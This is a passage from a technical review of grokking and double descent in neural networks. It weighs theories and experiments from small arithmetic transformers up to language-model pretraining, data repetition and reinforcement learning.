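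They also found that the sine of the required angle, multiplied by the norm at fitting, was nearly the same for tables of five sizes. Using the product from addition mod 53, where the angle was 73 degrees, they calculated an angle of 43.5 degrees for addition mod 113 and measured 44.3. This is an impressive held-out check of the angle, but it doesn't give the number of steps needed to reach that angle, and the timing formula doesn't include the angle.

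### Which model sizes grok

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, found that a transformer big enough to memorise its training set does not always grok. From measurements of storage capacity, they estimated that memorising half of the division table mod 113 takes about 55,000 parameters. Some networks with more than enough capacity to memorise their data still generalised without a delay.

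They proposed that a network groks when it can memorise faster than it can generalise. To measure the memorising time separately, they trained networks on random labels containing as much information as the real training set. They measured the generalising time by training networks normally on modular division. Both times fall as networks grow, but the memorising time falls faster, so it becomes the shorter of the two once networks are large enough.

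Song and Ye compared each crossing with the smallest size at which all ten networks showed a delay. Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the two sizes were almost perfectly correlated, although the crossing was typically about 48% too large. Their standard for grokking is loose because it counts a delay of a single epoch. The comparison also isn't fully independent, because the generalising time and the delay come from the same test-accuracy curves.

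Next they fitted a formula to each time, measured in epochs:

$$T_{\text{gen}} = A\,p^{a}P^{-b}, \qquad T_{\text{mem}} = B\,e^{\gamma f}.$$

Here p is the prime, P is the number of parameters and f is the share of the network's capacity that the training set would fill. The other letters are fitted constants. For p = 139, a network with 300,000 parameters should, according to the formulas, take about 270 epochs to memorise and 72 to generalise, so it should generalise without a delay. A network with a million parameters should take about 11 epochs to memorise and 19 to generalise, so it should grok.

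The training set grows roughly as p², which slows memorising. When Song and Ye extended the formulas to larger primes, the curves stopped crossing at about p = 168 (uncertainty range 149 to 193). Above that limit, no model of any size should grok consistently.

The results broadly agreed with the two formulas. At p = 197, 18 sizes between about 110,000 and 10 million parameters were tested, and at p = 199, 19 sizes were tested. No size showed a delay in all ten runs. A simple extrapolation from the smaller primes would have had consistent grokking begin at about 810,000 parameters for p = 197, so the formulas predicted the results better. Five sizes grokked consistently at primes above the limit (173, 181 and 191), but those primes lie within the uncertainty range.

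The disappearance of grokking is a smaller change than it sounds. At p = 197, Song and Ye also tested a network with 3.3 million parameters, and eight of the ten runs had a delay of one or two epochs. If they had used only the first five runs, they would have counted this network as grokking consistently.

The fitted formulas also failed more directly. They implied no crossing, but when Song and Ye measured both times at six primes from 173 to 197, the average curves crossed at every one. The formulas were therefore roughly right about the general outcome but wrong about the quantities they describe. The constants came only from smaller primes, so this is a held-out test with a mixed result. Song and Ye call these comparisons retrospective.

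Anyone who changes the training settings would also have to recalibrate the prediction. They tried seven weight decay settings on six primes but could locate both the crossing and the start of grokking in only 19 of the 42 combinations. Across those 19, the crossing still ranked the sizes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81, but grokking typically began at only 37% of the predicted size. The crossing also added no detectable information beyond the prime and the weight decay.

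### Why one timing law fits several mechanisms

The inverse-product law keeps appearing because it follows from an assumption that many theories share. Suppose a network has fitted its data, and that from then on weight decay is the only thing driving it, with the training loss merely keeping the fit intact. Each step then moves the weights by roughly

$$\Delta\theta \approx \eta\lambda\,g(\theta),$$

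where g depends on the current weights but not on η or λ. Doubling ηλ sends the network along the same path twice as fast, so everything on that path happens in half the number of steps.

The law doesn't depend on which event on the path causes generalisation. In *Omnigrok*, the cause is the norm reaching a suitable range, and in Lyu and colleagues' theory it is the network leaving the lazy regime. For Pracher and colleagues it is the useful features becoming strong enough, and in the linear model it is the disappearance of weights that the data can't reach. Varma and colleagues' generalising circuit could take over on the same schedule. If the law is equally likely under each theory, observing it doesn't change their relative odds. Kim acknowledges that the slow timescale isn't new and that several existing accounts share it.

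The law can still be evidence against theories outside this group. In the noise-driven account, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. In the March experiments, halving the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.001 roughly doubled the time to generalise. Given that doubling, the formula predicts that a further tenfold cut would multiply the time by several hundred thousand, but it rose by a factor of 57. The formula therefore fails badly in these experiments, although the noise-driven account may need a different one for AdamW.

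To choose between theories within the group, researchers have to change something for which the theories predict different results. One such test shrank all the weights once the network had fit the training data, and the result contradicted a simple norm threshold. In another, Kumar and colleagues changed only the labels, and the delay changed. To account for that, a formula based on the learning rate, weight decay and norms would need a different threshold for each set of labels, and the formulas so far don't include a way to calculate one.

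## Theories that explain both phenomena at once

Power and colleagues saw test loss fall a second time in their training run on division, but suspected that this had little to do with double descent. Several groups have since argued that grokking and double descent share a cause. If they do, findings about one should apply to the other, which gives a joint theory an unusual chance to make predictions.

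### Fast patterns and slow patterns

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, extended the idea that a network learns different things at different speeds, which others had used to explain double descent over training time. They treat a network as a collection of patterns, such as rules of thumb and memorised answers. At step t, pattern i gets a share pᵢ of the training examples right:

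$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}}.$$

Here γ is the largest share the pattern reaches, α is its learning speed and b is the step at which it reaches half that share. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. Each pattern has a fixed chance of being right on new examples, and test accuracy averages these chances over the patterns that succeed. If one pattern is "preferred", only that pattern counts wherever it succeeds.

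Davies and colleagues use three patterns. The network learns a heuristic first, which generalises well, and soon afterwards a memorising pattern, which doesn't. The third pattern is slow, generalises well and is preferred. Suppose that the heuristic and the slow pattern are always right on new examples, and the memorising pattern never is. The model then gives these results:

| | Heuristic's maximum | Slow pattern's maximum | Test accuracy before memorising | After memorising | At the end |
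|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double descent | 60% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 86% |
| Grokking | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The rows differ in only two numbers, but the model has twelve adjustable numbers across its three patterns. It also assumes that the slow pattern eventually dominates, so its match to two familiar curves is a fit after the fact.

Davies and colleagues found a heuristic in a real grokking run. In modular division, 0 divided by any divisor is 0, and the network learns this early, which lifts test accuracy slightly above chance. Accuracy then dips as the network memorises the training set. For any other dividend, each divisor gives a different answer, so an answer memorised from the training set is always wrong for a test equation with the same dividend. The dip weakens one of Power and colleagues' reasons for separating grokking from double descent, which was that test accuracy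 never dipped. The dip is tiny, though, because equations with a dividend of 0 make up only about 1% of the table, and Davies and colleagues needed a logarithmic plot to see it.

They also point to two similar earlier interventions. Heckel and Yilmaz removed a second descent by making a network's last layer learn more slowly, and Liu, Kitouni and colleagues sped up grokking by letting the embeddings learn faster than the decoder. Both changes made the early part of the network learn faster relative to the late part. These results are better evidence for a shared mechanism than the toy model is, although neither experiment was designed to test for one.

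### Grokking as the model grows

Davies and colleagues also claimed that enlarging a network works much like training it for longer. Double descent occurs as either network size or training time increases, so grokking should too. As networks grow, they should first fit the training data and generalise only at a larger size.

To check this, they trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division mod 97, for 400,000 steps each. Training accuracy became nearly perfect at smaller widths than test accuracy did. Between those widths, the test loss rose and then fell quickly. Xu and colleagues credit them with being the first to demonstrate grokking as model size increases.

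*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, which had a workshop version in 2022, correctly forecast that a known phenomenon would occur under a new condition, although the claim and the experiment appeared together. The result supports the link between model size and training time more than it supports the account of patterns. Nakkiran and colleagues had already put size and training time on one scale, effective model complexity, and anyone who accepted that scale could have made the same forecast.

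A simpler explanation is that size affects only the speed of ordinary grokking. If every network groks eventually and larger ones do so sooner, then after 400,000 steps the smaller networks will have memorised their data without yet generalising, while the larger ones will have done both.

The effect isn't universal either. Song and Ye's networks generalised as soon as they were large enough to fit their training data.

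### Four regimes of model size and data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, built on the circuit-efficiency theory, which holds that weight decay favours the circuit that needs smaller weights. They trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 113 and measured how two quantities depend on model size.

One was memorisation capacity, which they tested with random labels, and it grew with the network. The other was the critical dataset size, above which networks generalise, and it shrank. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to reach near-perfect test accuracy, and one of width 32 needed about 4,000. The two curves cross, which divides the combinations of model and dataset into four regimes:

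| Regime | Training set | What the network does |
|---|---|---|
| Progression | too large to memorise | memorises part of it, then partly generalises |
| Ungrokking | small enough to memorise, below the critical size | only memorises |
| Semi-grokking | close to the critical size | reaches a middling test accuracy late |
| Grokking | small enough to memorise, above the critical size | generalises late |

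(Varma and colleagues used "ungrokking" for networks that lose a general solution. Here it also covers networks that never had one.)

With little data, a network passes through the regimes in the order of the table as its size increases, so its test accuracy rises, falls and rises again. With plenty of data, it goes straight from progression to grokking, and accuracy only rises. Huang and colleagues therefore predicted that double descent over model size would appear only with small datasets.

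The dip in test accuracy shrank as the dataset grew. With 2,600 examples, test accuracy was zero for widths between 24 and 40. With 3,000 there was a slight dip, and with 4,000 or 5,000 there was none. Grokking over model size also disappeared with the larger datasets, which may be why Song and Ye's networks didn't show it.

At best, this is only partly a held-out test. Huang and colleagues had located the critical dataset size using widths from 32 to 64 and datasets of 2,000 to 4,000 examples, so they had already measured much of the region where the dip should be.

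Their other prediction was riskier. A task with a harder rule should have a larger critical dataset size, which should make double descent stronger for the same amount of data. They replaced a + b with (a + b)² and kept 3,000 examples. The slight dip in test accuracy became a deep one, reaching zero at width 24. They assumed that the new task had a larger critical size and didn't measure it, but they correctly predicted the direction of the change on a task they hadn't used to build the theory.

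Huang and colleagues' account conflicts with earlier work on the effect of more data. Nakkiran and colleagues found that extra data moved the peak in test error towards larger models, whereas in Huang and colleagues' account enough data removes the peak at every model size. The tasks are too different for one result to refute the other, but the conflict makes it harder to believe that both groups studied the same effect.

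### Mixing in random examples

Huang and colleagues then trained networks simultaneously on modular addition, with 3,000 examples, and on subtraction with random answers, which a network can only memorise. Test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the networks were about 1,570 times larger than those that could learn addition when trained on it alone.

They explain that the random task has no general solution, so the network must keep memorising it and can generalise on addition only when it has parameters left over. This explanation gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and they present the effect as a finding to explain, not as one of their predictions.

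Doubling the number of random examples from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference to the required network size, which fits this explanation badly. If the networks lacked spare capacity, the required size should have risen considerably.

Huang and colleagues found more support for this explanation by splitting each feed-forward layer, the part of a transformer that processes each position separately, into one section for addition and another for the random task. Much smaller networks then learned addition. So the two tasks seem to compete for the same parameters, even if total capacity isn't the limit.

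### A chain of linear steps

Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar took a different route in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, by looking for one measurement that tracks both phenomena. Instead of using the lazy-regime approximation once, around the starting weights, they apply it afresh at every training step and add up the results:

$$f_T(x) \approx f_0(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla f_{t-1}(x)\cdot\Delta\theta_t,$$

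where Δθ_t is the change in the weights at step t. For a network learning to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, this was orders of magnitude more accurate than a single approximation from the start, as long as the steps were small.

With squared error, each training step adds a weighted sum of the training labels to the prediction. The final prediction is therefore also a weighted sum of the labels, plus a term from the network's starting weights. One can then calculate the effective-parameter count separately for training and test inputs. The count is low when a prediction averages many labels.

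In networks learning to tell cats from dogs, the count for training inputs kept growing with width, while the count for test inputs fell past the interpolation threshold. The same gap opened over training time in two grokking experiments. One used enlarged starting weights and weight decay, and the other was based on Kumar and colleagues' polynomial task, where the weight norm grows. The gap also opened later when larger starting weights delayed generalisation.

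The polynomial task links the two phenomena most directly, because changing a single setting, ε, can produce either kind of curve. This setting controls how well the network's initial features suit the target. At ε = 0.5, the delay was short. At ε = 0.05, the test error rose and then fell, as in double descent, and the test count rose above the training count before dropping below it.

The measure needs no test labels, so it could in principle forecast when a network will generalise. But so far the experiments show only that the gap opens as test error improves, and opens later when the improvement comes later. They don't use an early measurement to predict a later result, or change the count to see whether test error changes too.

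The effective-parameter count also can't explain why the network's answers become correct. A model that predicts the average training label for every input has a count of only 1, but it is useless. A low count limits the damage from noise, but grokking on clean data also requires the network to find the rule.

### Features and readout

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split each network at its last layer. Everything before it is an encoder that turns inputs into features, and the last layer is a readout that turns features into answers. They argue that in grokking the readout adapts to the training data before the encoder has learned features that generalise.

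They mainly used three measurements:

- The critical dimension is roughly the number of random directions one must keep for the classes to remain separable. Good features need few.
- A linear probe is a new readout trained on frozen features. If it beats the network's own readout, the features are better than the network's answers suggest.
- Kernel alignment indicates how quickly a new readout would start to learn the labels from the current features. They compared it on training and test examples.

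They trained fully connected networks and transformers on modular addition, permutations and sparse parity. In every pairing of network and task, the critical dimension began to fall well before test accuracy began to rise. On test examples, about 5% to 50% of the total fall came before that point. This counts against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features should hardly change until then, though the evidence is weak where the figure was only 5%. The transformer learning sparse parity also grokked in only one of three runs.

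The evidence for a hasty readout is weaker. Kernel alignment was much higher on training examples than on test examples during the delay, and Chou and colleagues take this as a sign that the readout was learning in a direction biased towards the training set. But alignment is calculated from the features, not the readout's weights, so the gap could equally mean that the encoder itself was memorising. The gap was smaller in networks that didn't grok, but those runs differed in several ways. For the transformer on permutations, the runs that didn't grok used a smaller output scale, less weight decay and nearly twice as much training data.

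Chou and colleagues' results on images look quite different. In *Omnigrok*'s experiment on handwritten digits, the features got worse before test accuracy rose. Chou and colleagues call this spurious grokking and attribute it to an unusual training recipe. When they used ordinary starting weights and 10,000 images instead of 1,000, the delay and the warning signs both disappeared. Because they changed both settings together, we can't tell which one mattered.

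The double descent experiments used ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with 0%, 10% or 20% label noise. With noise, the features deteriorated while test accuracy fell, and a linear probe did better than the network. As test accuracy recovered, alignment with the noisy labels overtook alignment with the correct ones. Without noise, there was no double descent and none of these signs appeared.

That comparison confirms that noise causes the bump in this setting, which Nakkiran and colleagues had already shown, but it doesn't explain the second descent. If noisy labels increasingly dominate the readout's training during the recovery, test accuracy should get worse. The split into encoder and readout therefore offers a common way to describe grokking and double descent, but the features improve slowly throughout on arithmetic, while on noisy photographs they deteriorate first.

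### Differences that a joint theory must explain

Some unifying accounts rely mainly on similarities in when the two phenomena occur. De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *Two-phase perspective on deep learning dynamics*, propose that networks first fit their data quickly and then slowly compress what they have learned. They argue that in both phenomena generalisation begins well after training error reaches zero. That describes grokking, but in double descent generalisation often begins to improve earlier. In Kubo and colleagues' largest network, the test loss stopped rising and began to fall while the network was still fitting its noisy labels more closely.

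Grokking and double descent also differ in the role of label noise. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar found no double descent in networks telling 3s from 5s until they gave 20% of the training images noisy labels, whereas the standard grokking experiments use arithmetic tables without noise. But ResNets show double descent on clean CIFAR-100, and Huang and colleagues' networks show it on clean addition. A defender of a shared explanation could add that an arithmetic table is effectively noise for a network whose features can't express the rule. However, the noise in mislabelled photographs has no pattern for better features to capture.

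Weight decay is a harder problem for these theories. It usually makes networks generalise sooner in grokking, but in double descent it can stop them from learning their slow features, as Davies and colleagues acknowledge. They speculate that in grokking it mainly hinders memorising, but their model has no term for weight decay that would produce both effects. Huang and colleagues attribute the second rise in test accuracy to weight decay, yet tuning it removed the peak in test error in Nakkiran and colleagues' CIFAR-100 networks.

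The two phenomena also occur in different settings. Double descent appears in ordinary image classifiers and translation models, while Jeffares and van der Schaar note that grokking is mostly confined to small algorithmic datasets and weakens as the dataset grows.

The oldest form of double descent, the peak over model size in least squares, is the hardest for a joint theory to explain. It appears even when one calculates the minimum-norm solution directly, with no training steps and no weight decay. Theories based on different learning speeds, or on one circuit displacing another, can't explain this peak because the calculation involves neither. They may still explain double descent over training time, where Heckel and Yilmaz's experiments already favour an explanation based on different learning speeds.

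## What the theories predict about large models

Language models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Most of the networks used to develop the theories of double descent and grokking are thousands of times smaller than these models and train on much simpler data. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that both phenomena are edge cases, surprising behaviours that seldom occur when people train networks for practical use.

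They argue that the usual regularisation, including weight decay and early stopping, should remove double descent. This may be why the main scaling studies of language models and vision transformers, which measure how performance changes with size, generally don't show it. They add that attempts to find grokking in realistic settings have failed, except where researchers inflated the starting weights, as in *Omnigrok*.

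The absence of a phenomenon in large models supports a theory only if the theory applies to those models and implies that absence.

### How much a language model can store

Double descent should appear where a model can just fit its data, so locating it requires knowing how much the model can memorise. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this with random strings, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits of information. They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters and calculated how many bits of the training strings each model had stored. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for roughly 36,000 strings.

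They then trained similar models on short passages of web text. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell quickly once the data exceeded it. This is double descent over sample size. (Their abstract calls the improvement "grokking", but it comes from adding data, not from training longer.)

Nakkiran and colleagues predicted in 2019, with their hypothesis about effective model complexity, that the peak would be near this point. Morris and colleagues measured capacity on random strings, so the match on web text is a fair test of the peak's location. They offered their explanation afterwards, suggesting that a model that can't store every example separately has to share information between examples, and so learns general patterns. This can't explain the similar bump they found with random strings, which have no general patterns. On random strings, the test loss can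 only fall back to that of a uniform guess, as the model stops making confident wrong predictions.

Morris and colleagues also used capacity to predict how well someone could tell from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training data. They fitted a formula to small models and used it to choose dataset sizes that should give larger models scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96, and one with 125 million scored 0.53, 0.66 and 0.98. The predictions were fairly accurate for these models, which were not used in the fit, although the middle one was off by up to 0.09.

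The constant doesn't apply to every transformer. Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in their arithmetic models, perhaps partly because those models had to store just one answer per equation.

### Training on each passage once

Most language models see each passage about once, and a common rule is to train on 20 tokens per parameter. If each token carries about 4 bits that the model can't predict, this gives 80 bits of text per parameter, over 20 times what Morris and colleagues' models could store. Models trained this way are far below the interpolation threshold at every size, so Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis implies that larger models should do better, with no peak in test error. Scaling studies found this, but it is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the classical U-shaped curve implies the same for models that are small relative to their data.

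Most theories of grokking don't apply to this kind of training, because they explain what happens after a network has fitted its training set. If the network never fits the whole set, there is no delay between fitting it and generalizing to explain, so the absence of grokking is not evidence for or against these theories.

The effect of weight decay also changes when data repeat. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that weight decay did not help models with a billion parameters trained for one pass over 96 billion tokens. When the training set was 1 billion tokens repeated 96 times, weight decay improved the final results even for diffusion language models, which handle repeated data well.

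### Double descent from repeated text

Repeating text in the training data brings back the conditions for double descent. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens each, some of them repeated. When 90% of the tokens came from repeated text, test loss could fall, rise and fall again within one run. At 50%, the loss went through a long plateau instead of rising.

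Hernandez and colleagues found that repeating even a little text did harm. When 0.1% of the data appeared 100 times, making up 10% of training, a model with 800 million parameters did almost as badly as one with 340 million. The damage peaked when the loss on the repeated text approached zero, which fits the idea of a threshold. They recognised the curve as double descent but don't report having predicted it.

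In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues kept the repeated share of the training data at 10% and trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters, mostly with budgets close to 20 tokens per parameter. A moderate number of repeats again did the most harm. The harm peaked at about 1,400 repeats for the smallest model and about 155 for the largest. At its worst, the largest model performed only as well as one trained without repetition using two-thirds of the computing power. That estimate depends on a three-constant curve fitted to six runs.

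They also derived a similar peak in linear regression. Their model sees only some of the features that determine the label, so the hidden features act as noise. With r independent examples, the noise partly cancels. With r copies of one example, the errors are identical and add up, so their variance grows as r² instead of r. The average test error is

$$\|\beta_{\text{out}}\|^2\left[1+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(B^{-1}(C_u+r^2C_d)B^{-1}\right)\right],\qquad B=C_u+rC_d,$$

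where β_out holds the weights of the hidden features, and C_u and C_d summarise the unique and repeated inputs.

Suppose the model sees 50 features and trains on 900 unique examples plus 100 rows reserved for repeats. If the unique inputs vary equally in every direction and the repeated ones are perpendicular to each other, the formula gives roughly these results:

| Contents of the 100 rows | Extra error, as a share of the hidden signal's variance |
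|---|---|
| 100 different examples | 5.0% |
| 5 examples, 20 times each | 7.9% |
| 1 example, 100 times | 6.9% |

A single repeated example distorts the fit badly, but only in one direction. Five examples distort five directions and do more damage in total.

The linear model provides an independent derivation of the peak's shape, which Hernandez and colleagues had already observed. Chudnovsky and colleagues separately fitted the peak's location in language models and found that the worst number of repeats is roughly proportional to N^(−0.96) for N parameters. Extended to 800 million parameters, their formula gives about 66 repeats, reasonably close to the 100 that Hernandez and colleagues found. But at around 60 billion parameters it gives a single repeat, and for larger models it gives less than one, which is impossible. Chudnovsky and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can't give exact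 predictions for very large models.

### A rise in loss that tuning removes

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested the argument about regularisation more directly. They trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after they tuned the learning rate and the number of epochs. When they tuned weight decay as well, loss fell steadily as model size increased. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual value.

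Kim and colleagues note that their result agrees with the theory of optimally regularised regression, which includes Nakkiran and colleagues' 2020 theorem. Their result is the best example from language models of a theory correctly predicting the absence of the rise, because the theory implied that tuning the regularisation would remove it in conditions where it otherwise occurred.

The prediction still relied on analogy, since the theorem doesn't cover transformers. The untuned models also showed only a rise in loss, without a second descent, so anyone who believed that regularisation prevents overfitting could have expected the same result. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) supports the finding with 100 million tokens, where stronger weight decay and retuning cut the loss from 3.88 to 3.42.

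These results weaken one part of Jeffares and van der Schaar's argument. Regularisation removed the problem, but the standard amount was far too weak once the data repeated.

### Learning to combine facts

The closest match to grokking comes from a language-model architecture trained on invented facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on single facts, such as whom a person married and when the spouse was born, and on some of the conclusions that follow from pairs of them. They tested whether the model could draw new conclusions without writing out the intermediate step.

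With 2,000 entities, the network fitted its training data in about 14,000 steps, but its test accuracy was then at most 9.2%. Test accuracy became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Even after 2 million steps, the network had not learned to combine facts it had seen only separately during training.

The delay depended on the ratio of conclusions to single facts. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% test accuracy before it had finished fitting the training set. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against theories in which a critical amount of data determines whether a network groks.

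Circuit efficiency can explain both results. The 2,000-entity experiment had 38,000 single facts that could be combined, and 7.2 training conclusions for each. Memorising everything means storing about 312,000 items, while a circuit that combines facts needs at most two copies of each fact, or 76,000 items. Raising the ratio of conclusions to facts increases the storage needed for memorising relative to the combining circuit, but adding entities increases both in proportion. When Varma and colleagues predicted a critical dataset size, they assumed that the general solution needs no extra capacity as data are added. That holds for modular addition but not here, so the experiment limits where the critical size applies but does not refute the efficiency argument.

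Varma and colleagues had published that argument the year before, but Wang and colleagues applied it after seeing the effect of the ratio. They then confirmed that stronger weight decay shortens the delay, which was already known for arithmetic. Their analysis of the failure led to a more specific test. The model performs the second step of the reasoning in its upper layers, but training doesn't push those layers to store facts that it never uses there. Sharing weights between layers should therefore help, and it did.

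*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied a transformer that shares weights between layers. Networks used the same reasoning path on familiar kinds of data whether or not they had grokked. Late training seemed to connect memorised facts to a reasoning path they already had, and the grokked networks did not transfer to new facts as well as expected.

### Delayed improvement in ordinary pretraining

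Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained on about one pass through its text. They tested ten saved versions from its training run on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They found no general delay, but reported "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of training passages levelled off well before the model improved on related questions.

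This differs importantly from grokking on an arithmetic table. Li and colleagues counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stable, but they acknowledge that its loss can be low and stable before the model has seen it. They also grouped test questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, so the grouping itself partly produces a jump in each group's curve at about that time.

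OLMoE routes each input through a selection of smaller networks called experts. Li and colleagues found that as test scores rose, the routes for different passages became more alike and more consistent from layer to layer. These measures correlated with accuracy at above 0.9 in absolute value, but with at most ten versions of one model, many quantities that change steadily during training could correlate as strongly. The routing explanation was fitted after the fact, and none of the earlier theories had predicted the result.

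In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) object that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each version before testing it, so the improvement may not come from pretraining alone. They avoided fine-tuning by comparing the probabilities that models of 35 to 130 million parameters gave to paired sentences, such as "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". They compared results for pairs whose key phrase appeared word for word in the training text with results for pairs whose phrase didn't.

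The 60-million-parameter model reached 80% accuracy on the first group between 100 and 900 steps earlier for the five kinds of grammar in the final analysis. Random splits of the same sizes generally didn't produce a lag like this, but they don't control for the possibility that phrases in the text use more common words. Muckatira and colleagues also counted a phrase as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, possibly after the model had learned to judge it. The lag is real, but it is weak evidence that the model first memorised phrases and later found the rule.

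### A jump in reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries to solve problems, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn a reward more likely. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs for an unfamiliar puzzle game. Before training, the model solved none of the test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers gave partial credit during a warm-up, then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then climbed to nearly 100%.

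They call this grokking, but the model was failing on its training problems during the plateau, so theories that start from a perfect fit to the training data don't apply. The curve is more like those of Barak and colleagues' networks, which improved internally while their accuracy stayed near chance.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives a similar plateau and jump for training on a mixture of short and long problems. If the long problems are much harder, the model gets almost no reward on them, but training on the short ones keeps improving features that both need. Eventually the model solves enough long problems to learn from them directly. The theorem came after Sun and colleagues' experiment and covers a different training setup, so it supports their result only by analogy.

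### What an edge case can refute

Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that researchers should keep studying both phenomena because artificial cases can test or refute broad theories, even if explaining the cases themselves has little practical value. For example, Belkin and colleagues' frozen-layer networks refute any theory that implies test error must keep rising once a model is large enough to overfit, even though those networks aren't a practical way to read handwriting. Small experiments also take little enough compute that researchers can repeat them many times while changing one cause at a time.

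Passing such a test doesn't show that a theory holds for large models, because a theory could explain every result on arithmetic tables without implying anything about a model trained on each passage only once.

Training conditions that are unusual now could also become more common. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% each year, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold each year. If developers respond by repeating more of their data, more language models will train under the conditions in which Hernandez and colleagues found double descent.
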